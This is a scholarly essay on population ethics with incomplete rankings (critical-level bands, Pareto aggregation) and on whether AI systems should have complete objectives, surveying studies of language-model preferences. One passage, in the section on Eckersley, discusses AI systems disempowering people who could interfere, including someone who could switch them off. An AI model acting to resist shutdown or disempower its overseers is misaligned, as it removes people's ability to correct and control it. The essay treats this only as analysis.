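Whether two lotteries tie can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. In the lotteries J and K from the proof of Proposition 1, Bob has 10 on heads and 2 on tails, while Ann lives at 4 on heads in J and on tails in K. The outcomes of J are (14, −2) and (2, −6), and those of K are (10, 2) and (6, −10). Both lotteries are gap-free and average (8, −4), so they are equally good. But if Bob has 5 on heads instead of 10, the outcomes of J become (9, −7) and (2, −6), which are incomparable, so J has a gap. K then has one too, and the ranking in Lederman's proof leaves J and K unranked, even though Ann and Bob still have nothing to gain or lose from the choice between them.

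Personal Good can also fail when the same people exist whatever happens and each person's welfare is completely ordered. Let the two numbers in the fruit example stand for changes in Ann's and Bob's welfare, and suppose that no gain to one of them can outweigh a loss to the other. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) gives each of them an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 2. So does a toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), so Personal Good implies that the two tosses are equally good. But in Lederman's theory, only the first is better than (0, 0). Protecting Personal Good for a fixed population requires a complete ranking of the *outcomes* in which those people exist, which the critical band provides but this example lacks.

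Giving up Independence therefore avoids Lederman and colleagues' Proposition 2, but not Tarsney and colleagues' argument about artists and bankers. Someone who gives up Independence can keep Personal Good for gap-free lotteries, but not for all lotteries.

### What the change costs

The restriction to gap-free lotteries matters for ordinary planning. An even chance of A or B has an expected population of 125 and an expected total welfare of 2,125. Expected multi-utility ranks it above any policy that is certain to give 125 people less than 17 each. Under Negative Dominance, it can be better only if those 125 people would have 16.4 or less, because only then is B itself at least as good as the certain policy. If they would have between 16.4 and 17, the planner can't rank the lottery above the certain policy, as expected multi-utility does. Evaluating a policy also takes more work, because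 the planner has to check whether its possible outcomes are comparable with each other, as well as calculate its expected welfare and expected number of people.

The failures of Independence also need an explanation. In Lederman's theory, a coin toss for four apples is as good as nothing and so is one for four oranges, but an even chance of playing one game or the other is not. The theory also rejects the regrouping in step 3 of the proof. Blocking one of these two steps would be enough to avoid the contradiction, and Lederman leaves open whether a theory of this kind could keep the first. Economists have long questioned Independence because of the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people seem to violate it for the sake of security. But those who defend such choices usually say that rationality permits risk aversion, not that it requires it. The consumer is neutral about risk,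 so a desire for security can't explain why she should violate the axiom. (Whether agents like her are open to exploitation over a series of choices is a question for a later section.)

Francis and Gustafsson think the mistake lies in Negative Dominance instead. Suppose a job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the certain package, even if they didn't prefer it to either result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson object that Negative Dominance makes people care about how results rank overall, in addition to the money and holiday that determine the ranking. Lederman makes a similar objection to defenders of Independence, who have to say that someone in the consumer's position must prefer a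 gamble because of some feature of the gamble as a whole, and not because she prefers any of its prizes. He thinks neither side has fully explained its position, and he doesn't commit to giving up Independence.

He also notes that people have an interest in how their lives will go, whereas dimensions of value such as apples, salaries and days of holiday have no interests. If a lottery improves each person's prospects, that seems to be a reason in its favour, but there is no similar reason to accept a gamble that does well on each dimension. The case for giving up Independence is therefore stronger for one person weighing several goods than for a planner comparing populations. A planner who gave it up would have to call some lotteries no better even though they improve some people's prospects and worsen nobody's.

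## When the people affected have incomplete preferences themselves

Proposition 1 allows incomparability only between lotteries with different expected numbers of people, because it assumes that each person's welfare is a single number and that outcomes with the same people are always comparable. Both assumptions may fail for real people. Patricia could not rank an artist's life against a banker's, so ordinary numbers can't describe her welfare in both. A planner who knows exactly what Ann and Bob want may still be unable to tell whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss.

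Danan and colleagues give two reasons to allow for gaps in individual preferences. Some people really can't decide. Others have complete preferences that an observer can identify only in part. An AI system that infers what people want from their choices would often be in that observer's position. The model represents both cases with a set of utility functions for each person.

### Two people with two utility functions each

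Suppose a town can build a park, a library or nothing. Ann's preferences follow two utility functions, a and a′, and Bob's follow b and b′.

| Option | a | a′ | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Library | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Bob would both rather have either the park or the library than nothing. But neither can compare the two, because each has one function that ranks the park higher and one that ranks the library higher.

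Danan and colleagues consider a fixed population and lotteries over finitely many outcomes, and assume that society's ranking also has an expected multi-utility representation. Their weaker condition is *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. They prove that this holds exactly when every social utility function has the form

Σ (αᵢuᵢ − βᵢvᵢ) + constant,

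where uᵢ and vᵢ both come from person i's set, and the weights αᵢ and βᵢ are at least 0. In Harsanyi's setting each person has only one function, which can have a positive or a negative weight. Here one of Ann's functions can count in favour of an option while another of her functions counts against it.

For example, the social function could be a − 2a′, which gives the park 1, the library −5 and nothing 0. Society would then prefer nothing to the library, although Ann and Bob both prefer the library. Pareto indifference doesn't rule this out, because Ann is never indifferent between two different lotteries over these options. She would have to be indifferent under both a and a′, and that happens only if the lotteries are identical. (With more outcomes, as Danan and colleagues show, some social functions can't be built from a single function per person, even with negative weights.)

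Under the stronger condition, *Pareto preference*, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. This removes the negative terms, so every social function must be a constant plus a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no weight below 0. (The sets include averages of their members, so two positive terms for the same person reduce to one.) The result requires a technical condition, which holds whenever finitely many functions are enough to describe each person's preferences.

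With equal weights, there are four basic combinations:

| Social function | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 6 |
| a + b′ | 9 | 7 |
| a′ + b | 8 | 7 |
| a′ + b′ | 5 | 8 |

If society uses all four, it can't compare the park with the library. But Pareto preference also allows it to use a + b alone, which gives a complete ranking with the park at the top, even though neither member of society can compare the park with the library.

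Social preferences can also have more gaps than individual preferences. Suppose Ann has only the function a and Bob has only b′, so both have complete preferences. If Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is θ, the park leads the library by 4 − 2θ. For a planner who accepts every θ between ½ and 3, this lead ranges from 3 to −2, so the two buildings are incomparable. The gap comes entirely from the range of weights the planner accepts when comparing Ann with Bob.

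### How many gaps society must keep

If Ann is truly undecided, nothing in her preferences favours a over a′, and a planner who uses only a attributes to her a preference she doesn't have. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies conditions that limit the planner's freedom to do this. One of them, *Pareto Incomparability*, requires that society not compare two lotteries if no individual can compare them. In the town, this rules out using a + b alone, or any other single function.

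Kurata and Nakamura derive only a partial result from this axiom. Take two functions from each person's set, and suppose that no function in this selection is a combination of the others and a constant. Pareto Incomparability then implies that some social function combines them, with weights of zero or more on the first function in each pair and zero or less on the second. The converse doesn't hold, and with two people the result applies only if there are at least five outcomes. Negative weights are possible because the axiom only restricts where society's preferences must have gaps, and reversing all of those preferences would leave the gaps unchanged.

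Their main theorem uses a stronger axiom, *Pareto\**: if nobody thinks that p is at least as good as q, society shouldn't either. This also covers cases where only some people are undecided. If Ann prefers the park and Bob can't compare the two buildings, nobody thinks the library is at least as good as the park. Society may then prefer the park or leave the two unranked, but it may not rank the library at least as high as the park.

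The theorem assumes that there is some pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks the same way, as all four functions rank the library above nothing. Pareto\* then holds exactly when, for every combination of individual functions, some social function is a weighted sum of the functions in it. This limits which functions society may leave out of its set, while Pareto preference limits which it may include, since each social function must be a weighted sum of the functions in some combination. If everyone has the same set of utility functions, the two axioms together require society to have that set too, whereas Pareto preference alone would let it keep only part of the set.

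Even so, society's preferences may have few gaps. Pareto\* directly requires a gap only where every individual has one, so one person with complete preferences is enough to stop it from directly requiring any. The weights can also be 0 for everyone but one person. If Bob had only the function b, society could adopt b and ignore Ann without violating either axiom. Giving both people equal weight avoids this, but Bob's preference would still decide the outcome, because society would use a + b and a′ + b, which both favour the park.

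Whether society should keep a gap that everyone shares depends on what explains it. If Ann and Bob are undecided, leaving the park and the library unranked respects their preferences. But if they have complete preferences that the planner hasn't identified, the gap only reflects the planner's ignorance. Pareto Incomparability is then much less compelling, because Ann and Bob might both prefer the park, and the planner would have a reason to ask them.

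### One ranking of lives for everyone

None of these results assumes that we can compare Ann's welfare with Bob's. McCarthy and colleagues do assume such comparisons, but allow them to be incomplete. They use a single ranking of prospects, the *individual preorder*, which ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when P is at least as good for any one person as Q is for that person or anyone else. Each prospect is a lottery over *welfare states*, which describe everything that matters to how well off someone is and can include the person's tastes. Incomparability between two lives that Ann might lead and incomparability between Ann's life and Bob's are therefore both gaps in the same ranking.

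Three axioms connect this ranking to the social one:

- *Anteriority*: if each person has the same prospect in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if everyone is certain to end up in the same welfare state as everyone else, society ranks lotteries as the individual preorder ranks the prospects they give each person.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: exchanging people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

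If we assign the positions in a fixed-population lottery to people at random, Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the new lottery is exactly as good as the original. Each person now has the same prospect, the average of everyone's original prospects. Anteriority then lets us replace this lottery with an equally good one in which a single draw from that average prospect decides everyone's welfare state. Reduction to Prospects requires society to compare lotteries of this last kind by their prospects, so it must compare any two lotteries for the population by comparing the prospects of someone who has an equal chance of being each person.

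This argument doesn't rely on completeness, continuity or Independence. The individual preorder determines the whole social ranking, so the planner can't choose which gaps to keep. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the social ranking is complete if and only if the individual preorder is.

The same method works for populations of different sizes if we add non-existence to the list of welfare states. Suppose that the 100 people who would live at 20 under policy A are among the 150 who would live at 15 under policy B. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the 150 would have a two-thirds chance of living at 20 and a one-third chance of not existing under A, but would be certain to live at 15 under B. If the utility functions assign non-existence values from 0 to 8, the prospect under A is worth between 13.3 and 16. B's value of 15 falls within that range, so A and B are incomparable.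 The range from 0 to 8 is the critical band, which here reflects incomplete preferences between lives and non-existence.

McCarthy and colleagues also need *Omega Independence*, the condition that adding the same chance of non-existence to two prospects doesn't change how they rank. Without it, how two policies compare could depend on how many people who are certain not to exist we include in the average. We can read the ranking as a comparison between populations in which only one person might exist, so McCarthy and colleagues don't have to assume that existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence.

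### Swapping two lives

Suppose either Ann will be an artist and Bob a banker, or the other way round, and neither life is better for either of them. Pareto Incomparability implies that the two outcomes are incomparable. But if their welfare depends only on which life they lead, the same welfare states occur in both outcomes, and anonymity implies that the outcomes are equally good.

The approaches conflict because they combine utility functions differently. Let u give the artist's life 12 and the banker's 8, and let u′ give them 8 and 12.

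| Functions used | Ann artist, Bob banker | Ann banker, Bob artist |
|---|---|---|
| u for both | 20 | 20 |
| u′ for both | 20 | 20 |
| u for Ann, u′ for Bob | 24 | 16 |
| u′ for Ann, u for Bob | 16 | 24 |

McCarthy and colleagues always apply the same function to everyone, which gives a tie. Pareto\* requires checking every combination of functions, and the last two rows make the outcomes incomparable.

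McCarthy and colleagues therefore use a narrower principle, which is part of a condition they call *Full Pareto*. Two options are incomparable for society if they are incomparable for each person affected, those people have prospects as good as one another's within each option, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann and Bob will either both be artists or both be bankers, the outcomes are incomparable. But the principle doesn't apply if they only swap careers.

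This restriction makes sense if u and u′ represent uncertainty or vagueness about a shared standard of welfare, since it would be odd to apply one standard to Ann and another to Bob. It makes less sense if they represent Ann's and Bob's own unsettled tastes, which could develop in different directions. But then a banker's life with Ann's tastes may not be the same welfare state as a banker's life with Bob's. If so, exchanging careers would not exchange their welfare states, and anonymity would not imply a tie. A planner therefore has to decide whether two people with the same job and income are equally well off before using either principle.

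*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) returns to preferences without comparisons between people. One of its axioms implies Incomparability Transmission, a premise in the argument about artists and bankers. So when only Ann is affected, a planner can't fill the gap in her preferences by picking one of her utility functions. For a finite population, the social ranking is still given by a sum of individual utilities, although these can now be vectors instead of single numbers. For an infinite population, the rule may not be a sum, but it is one if each lottery involves only finitely many possible people. The infinite case can also help with a finite society, because a planner who doesn't know someone's preferences can represent that person as an infinite set of possible types.

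### Where a gap comes from

If the individual preorder has an expected multi-utility representation, then in the framework of McCarthy and colleagues the social ranking has one too. Each individual function u produces a social function that gives an outcome the value

Σ [u(wᵢ) − u(Ω)]

where the sum runs over everyone who exists, wᵢ is person i's welfare state, and Ω stands for non-existence. The number u(Ω) has the role of the critical level c. Proposition 1 describes the special case in which all the functions agree about lives and differ only in u(Ω).

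Gaps can come from three kinds of disagreement between the functions.

| Source of the gap | How the functions differ | Simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own options | In the values they give one person's possible lives | One person and two lives |
| Comparisons between people | In how much one person's gains count against another's | Two people, one of whom gains while the other loses |
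| Population size | In the value they give non-existence | One person who may or may not exist |

When Ann has only a and Bob has only b′, the gap between the park and the library belongs in the second row. We can describe it with functions that assign a to Ann's welfare states and θb′ to Bob's, for each θ between ½ and 3. The critical level is irrelevant because the same people exist whichever building the town chooses. By contrast, the gap between A and B could come only from disagreement about u(Ω), because everyone's welfare in that case was an agreed number.

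More information about people's preferences could therefore close some gaps in the first row but leave the others open. Even if Ann and Bob tell the planner everything they want, their answers may not determine θ, and they don't determine the critical level for someone who may never exist.

But the three sources can't always be separated. Danan and colleagues describe a society that gives the first person three-quarters of the weight when it uses one of the second person's functions, and a quarter when it uses the other. Society couldn't produce the same ranking by choosing the weights and functions independently.

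The same can happen with critical levels. Suppose a strict account of welfare puts the 100 lives in A at 18 and has a critical level of 8, while a generous account puts them at 22 and has a critical level of 0. Both accounts put the 150 lives in B at 15.

| Account | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (18, critical level 8) | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Generous (22, critical level 0) | 2,200 | 2,250 |

B is better on both accounts. But a planner who recorded only that the lives in A are worth between 18 and 22, and that the critical level is between 0 and 8, would also have to consider a value of 22 with a critical level of 8. That combination gives A 1,400 and B 1,050, so the planner would conclude that the policies are incomparable. This incomparability would come from treating two connected disagreements as independent.

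## Whether an AI system should have one complete objective

Peter Eckersley uses population ethics to argue, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), that an AI system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, or any other objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He has in mind software that allocates doctors' time, assesses defendants' risk to society or controls weapons, as well as future systems that take important actions without their designers' input. Governments already use complete measures for similar decisions. Britain's National Health Service, for example, counts life-years weighted by their quality. Eckersley thinks an AI system that adopted such a measure would have the same problems as the measure itself.

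### Four populations in a circle

The argument starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One, from 2000, shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. Two of these are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. A third is that one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off. A fourth is that no number of excellent new lives could make up for lowering one person from a barely good life to a slightly bad one.

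A second theorem is simpler. It shows that four conditions conflict:

- *Quality*: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality Aversion*: for any well-off group and any two lower welfare levels, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups lived at the middle level.
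- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: adding people with positive welfare while raising everyone else's welfare doesn't make things worse.

Here is an example, with each population's value at the two ends of the critical band from 0 to 8.

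| Population | People | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Mixed | 100 at 101 and 9,900 at 1 | 20,000 | −60,000 |
| All at 2 | 10,000 at 2 | 20,000 | −60,000 |
| All at 3 | 10,000 at 3 | 30,000 | −50,000 |

Suppose that Excellent is the population that Quality guarantees exists, and that 9,900 extra people are enough for Inequality Aversion. (If not, larger numbers will do.) By Quality, Excellent is at least as good as All at 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, All at 3 is better than All at 2. By Inequality Aversion, All at 2 is at least as good as Mixed. So Excellent is better than Mixed. But in Mixed, everyone from Excellent is better off and the extra people have positive welfare, so Dominance Addition implies that Mixed isn't worse than Excellent.

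Eckersley considers several ways to give an AI system a complete objective before he rejects the idea. The system could learn its objective from human feedback, but any complete ranking it learned would also violate some condition. Designers could trade off total against average welfare, but an exchange rate that looks sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant in a much larger one. They could also accept one of the unwelcome implications, as Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

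### Two kinds of uncertain objective

Eckersley's first proposal is a partially ordered objective. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle like this one must then become gaps. If there were only one gap, the other comparisons would form a chain linking its two options, and transitivity would make them comparable. The band from 0 to 8 leaves exactly two gaps in this cycle. All at 3 is better than All at 2, and All at 2 and Mixed are equally good, but Excellent is incomparable with both Mixed and All at 3. Eckersley cites Broome's vague critical level as a plausible example of an uncertain objective.

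The second proposal is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. This also has a minimum error. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four links in the cycle, so the probabilities that the links are wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one link must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong. For a cycle with n + 1 links, Eckersley's bound is 1/(n + 1). Spreading the probability evenly over critical levels from 0 to 8 does much worse than this minimum, giving All at 3 a 25% chance of being better than Excellent and Mixed an 87% chance of being worse.

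A system of the second kind could still have a complete objective. If it measures welfare in the same unit at every critical level and maximises the average value across them, it will choose as if the critical level were 4. To avoid this, it needs another rule. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best.

### Do gaps solve the problem?

The second theorem is as much a problem for partial rankings as for complete ones. Its derivation used transitivity but not completeness, so every transitive ranking, complete or not, violates at least one of the four conditions. The band violates Quality, because Excellent isn't at least as good as All at 3. Quality requires one population to be at least as good as the other, and incomparable populations don't meet that requirement, although Eckersley calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" in such a case.

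His inference therefore also needs the premise that leaving a comparison open in a ranking is less bad than getting it backwards. I think this premise is the crux, and that it is plausible for an adviser.

A total utilitarian system would recommend replacing Excellent with All at 3. A system using the band would count the replacement as neither an improvement nor a loss, so its ranking would give no reason to refuse if someone else proposed it. Gaps also have unwelcome implications, such as the Weak Sadistic Conclusion and the conflict with Negative Dominance.

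Eckersley's worry about building contested choices into machines applies to partial objectives too, since someone has to decide which comparisons to leave open. A designer who chose the band from 0 to 8 would commit the system to adding up the value of lives, which average utilitarians and many egalitarians reject.

Eckersley has another reason for wanting uncertain objectives. Many researchers fear that a powerful system with almost any specific goal would try to disempower people who might interfere with it. Eckersley conjectures that systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always do this, and that systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the exception is large, because someone who can switch a system off may threaten its plans under every critical level.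 Gaps in a system's preferences restrain it only where its utility functions rank the options differently, and more control may be useful under all of them.

### The argument for a single sum

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite case. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.) The post assumes that every person and the AI obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that everyone has the same preference between at least one pair of options. The AI then maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Any other objective, such as one with an extra term for equality, could lead it to choose something that everyone thinks is worse.

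The first assumption includes completeness, so the argument can't show that an AI needs a complete objective. The warning also doesn't apply to every partial objective. The theorem of Danan and colleagues allows an AI to use several weighted sums and rank one option above another only when every sum does. If no weight is negative and each sum gives at least one person a positive weight, the AI would agree with every unanimous preference, even though it would leave some pairs of options unranked.

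The author added a note saying that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and suggesting that this be the people alive now. Counting the preferences of a changing population would give an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to change the total. Present people's preferences alone might rank policies A and B, but the interests of the 50 extra people in B would count only if someone alive now cared about them. Eckersley notes that learning methods that pool existing agents' preferences may already commit a system to a contested position in population ethics.

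One commenter objects to the first assumption on grounds of fairness. Suppose one agent wants the universe full of paperclips and another wants it full of staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight for control. An AI that left neither worse off in expectation would have to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a toss can't be worth more than both its outcomes. This is an objection to Independence, and it would apply even to a complete ranking.

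Another reason to want one objective is that a system without one might be easy to exploit. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, warn that a lack of stable preferences could expose AI systems to "Dutch-booking", in which someone offers an agent a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss. But preferences can be stable without being complete. An agent that always uses the same band from 0 to 8 still leaves some options unranked. Whether it loses out depends on how it chooses between those options, which the next section discusses.

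### Aligning a system with partial agreement

Korinek and Balwit (2022) also recommend a partial objective, but their reason is that people disagree. *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. Ideal social alignment would require society to rank the relevant choices completely. But voting can produce cycles, and Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is general. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that, in practice, a system is socially aligned if its choices respect the partial ordering on which people generally agree.

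The critical band can arise from disagreement among citizens. Suppose every citizen ranks populations by a single critical level, and the levels they favour run from 0 to 8. The comparisons on which they all agree are then exactly those of the band. A socially aligned adviser could recommend A or B but not C, even if every citizen had a complete ranking and thought the others were mistaken.

Korinek and Balwit suggest extending the ordering to comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, but this can bring the cycles back. If ten people rank ten policies in the same circular order, each starting from a different policy, then nine of them prefer the first policy to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine prefer the tenth to the first. A 90% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee an ordering. Eckersley's bound involves the same arithmetic, since it allows each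 link in a ten-link cycle to have a 90% chance of being right.

They also claim in a note, citing Eckersley, that maximising a sum of utilities may produce outcomes that are worse for some people and better for nobody. That can't happen in a fixed population if everyone's utility has positive weight, because such an outcome always has a lower sum than the alternative. Eckersley's examples concern populations of different sizes, and the difficulty there is that maximising a sum conflicts with other moral principles.

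Designers can't avoid moral philosophy by taking a ranking from public opinion. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three tasks: combining different values, combining judgements under uncertainty, and combining the views of different people. They argue that combining people's views can't replace the other two tasks, because designers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. Deciding whose views count is especially awkward for A and B, because some of the people with the most at stake may never exist.

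Baum and Slavkovik also divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages, which helps to answer the worry that a system with gaps in its ranking would have no direction. Eckersley himself says that an agent with a partial order is "left torn and unable to act" when it reaches a gap. In Baum and Slavkovik's scheme, the system first evaluates its options, perhaps only in a partial ranking, then classifies them as permissible or impermissible, and finally selects one. For the three policies, evaluation ranks A and B above C, classification could rule out C, and selection between A and B could use other considerations. The last stage needs a rule, but that rule doesn't have to be a claim about which population is better.

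To use such a scheme, a system has to recognise gaps in its ranking of options. Kangyu Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed as optimisers can't do this. Some combine their objectives in a weighted sum, which leaves no gaps. Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Such a list doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, or from options that anyone could rank. In Wang's example, it could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

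Expected multi-utility has neither limitation in principle. It distinguishes equally good options from incomparable ones. With a limited range of exchange rates, which the designer has to choose, it also ranks preventing a catastrophe above eating cake, just as a bounded band ranks A above C when an unlimited one doesn't.

### What language models do

No published source appears to document an AI system that uses a critical band. Researchers have instead studied whether language models' choices fit a single complete ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility scale to the answers. The scale fitted larger models' answers better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples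 formed a cycle.

This is good evidence of transitivity but poor evidence of completeness, because the instructions allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models gave more consistent answers when the same comparison appeared in different forms. But a model that picks each option half the time might be treating them as equal or incomparable, or answering at random.

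The answer format can also create preferences that disappear when a model can answer neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares a four-point answer scale, which forces a preference, with a five-point scale that has a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o ranked lives by country on the first scale but appeared to value them equally on the second. A neutral answer could still mean either a tie or a gap in the model's preferences. To distinguish the two, researchers could apply the small-improvement test by adding a life to one side.

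Later studies have found mixed evidence on how coherent the preferences are. Wang and colleagues required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose, and found fewer cycles in more capable models. They also report that a parallel study by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models with graded series of outcomes, comparing each step with a fixed alternative. A coherent model should favour the outcomes in a series more as they improve by its own standards. The trend was usually in the right direction, but on average only 59.5% of results were strictly in order, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across models. Forcing models to answer comparisons inside a gap could produce some of this disorder, so the disorder doesn't show whether their preferences are inconsistent or incomplete.

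Even a utility function that accurately predicts an AI system's answers to a questionnaire may not be the objective that the system pursues in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Direct instructions to make an effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models were able to improve their work.

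An adviser may not need preferences of its own if it can apply a partial ranking that people give it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. In one task, the models had to compare two bundles using someone's ranking of single items. When the ranking didn't settle which bundle was better, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They usually didn't mention that this was an assumption.

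When the models had to work out whether a list of comparisons ranked a particular pair, Claude and Gemini often gave a ranking that did not follow from the list. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and declared pairs incomparable that the list did rank. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini detect gaps, but led Claude to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient. Newer models may do better, but an adviser that uses a critical band would be safer if it left the comparison to ordinary code, which only has to check the two ends of the band.

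None of these experiments is about whether to create people, and there appears to be no published study of models' judgements about population size. The closest evidence is about saving lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits the value models give to numbers of lives, so that going from 100 to 200 lives adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Someone can value each additional rescue less without holding any view about additional births, so this finding doesn't show how models would rank populations. If they ranked populations by the same curve, they would hold a variable-value view, which Personal Good excludes.

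Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on life-and-death dilemmas and found that the distance between model and human choices shrank by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in model size. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) finds that models strongly endorse impartial concern for others' welfare and reject harming some people to help others. Total utilitarians, average utilitarians and defenders of a critical band can all be impartial, so this finding doesn't show which of their rankings a model would follow.

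A study of population size would also have to account for wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to a moral dilemma. When the dilemma was reworded to remove problems of framing and memorisation, 99% to 100% of the model's answers were utilitarian. Asking a model once whether it prefers policy A or policy B would therefore reveal little. Researchers would need to vary the wording and the order of the policies, allow "equally good" and "cannot be ranked" as separate answers, and repeat the question with a slightly improved version of A.

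## How an AI system could choose between unranked options

With a critical band from 0 to 8, an adviser can discard policy C but has no verdict between A and B. It still has to recommend something, so it needs a rule for choosing as well as a ranking. An AI system could proceed in four steps:

1. For each option, estimate the expected total of transformed welfare, T, and the expected number of people, N, which are the only two numbers the ranking uses.
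2. Fix the band. People should do this before anyone sees the options, since otherwise they could adjust the band to protect a favourite.
3. Work out each option's value at both ends of the band, which here means T and T − 8N. Delete every option that some other option at least matches at both ends and beats at one or both.
4. Choose from the remaining options by a further rule.

This procedure applies the theorems but isn't part of them. Step 1 is probably the hardest in practice, because it requires forecasting how many people will live and how well their whole lives will go. Step 3 is simple arithmetic. The theorems don't help with step 4.

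### A compromise that is never best

Suppose the government considers a fourth policy, D, under which 125 people would live at 16.96.

| Option | Value at critical level c | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 people at 20) | 2,000 − 100c | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| B (150 people at 15) | 2,250 − 150c | 2,250 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| C (150 people at 12) | 1,800 − 150c | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 600 |
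| D (125 people at 16.96) | 2,120 − 125c | 2,120 | 1,620 | 1,495 | 1,120 |

Step 3 deletes C and keeps A, B and D. D beats A when the critical level c is below 4.8 and beats B when c is above 5.2, so neither A nor B beats D across the whole band. But at every critical level, either A or B is best.

Two well-known rules differ on whether the system may choose D. *Maximality* lets the system choose any option that no other option beats, which allows A, B and D. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that allows an option only if it is best under at least one of the utility functions. This rule allows A and B but forbids D.

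Levi's rule is attractive if there is one correct critical level and the system doesn't know what it is. Either A or B might be the best option, but D certainly isn't. Even so, D could be a sensible hedge, because it never falls more than 130 units behind the best option, while A can fall 250 behind and B 150. Whether Levi's rule allows D also depends on what else is available. The rule excludes D when A and B are both available, but would allow it if only one of them were.

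The disagreement disappears if the system can randomise. A fair coin toss between A and B has the same expected population as D and an expected total 5 units higher, so it is better than D at every critical level. If the menu includes the toss, step 3 deletes D, so neither rule selects it. More generally, if the menu includes every lottery over its options and an option is not best at any level in the band, then some single lottery is better than that option at every level in the band.

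But the toss violates Negative Dominance, since D is incomparable with both A and B. Someone who accepts that principle will keep D on the list.

### Rules that always give an answer

Decision theorists have several rules that would select a single policy from A, B and D. Three common ones each select a different policy.

| Option | Lowest value in the band | Average value over the band | Largest regret |
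|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 1,600 | 250 |
| B | 1,050 | 1,650 | 150 |
| D | 1,120 | 1,620 | 130 |

A cautious system might choose A, the option with the highest worst-case value. A system that averaged each option's values, giving every critical level equal weight, would choose B. An option's *regret* at a critical level is the amount by which its value falls short of the best option's value at that level, and a system that minimized the largest regret would choose D.

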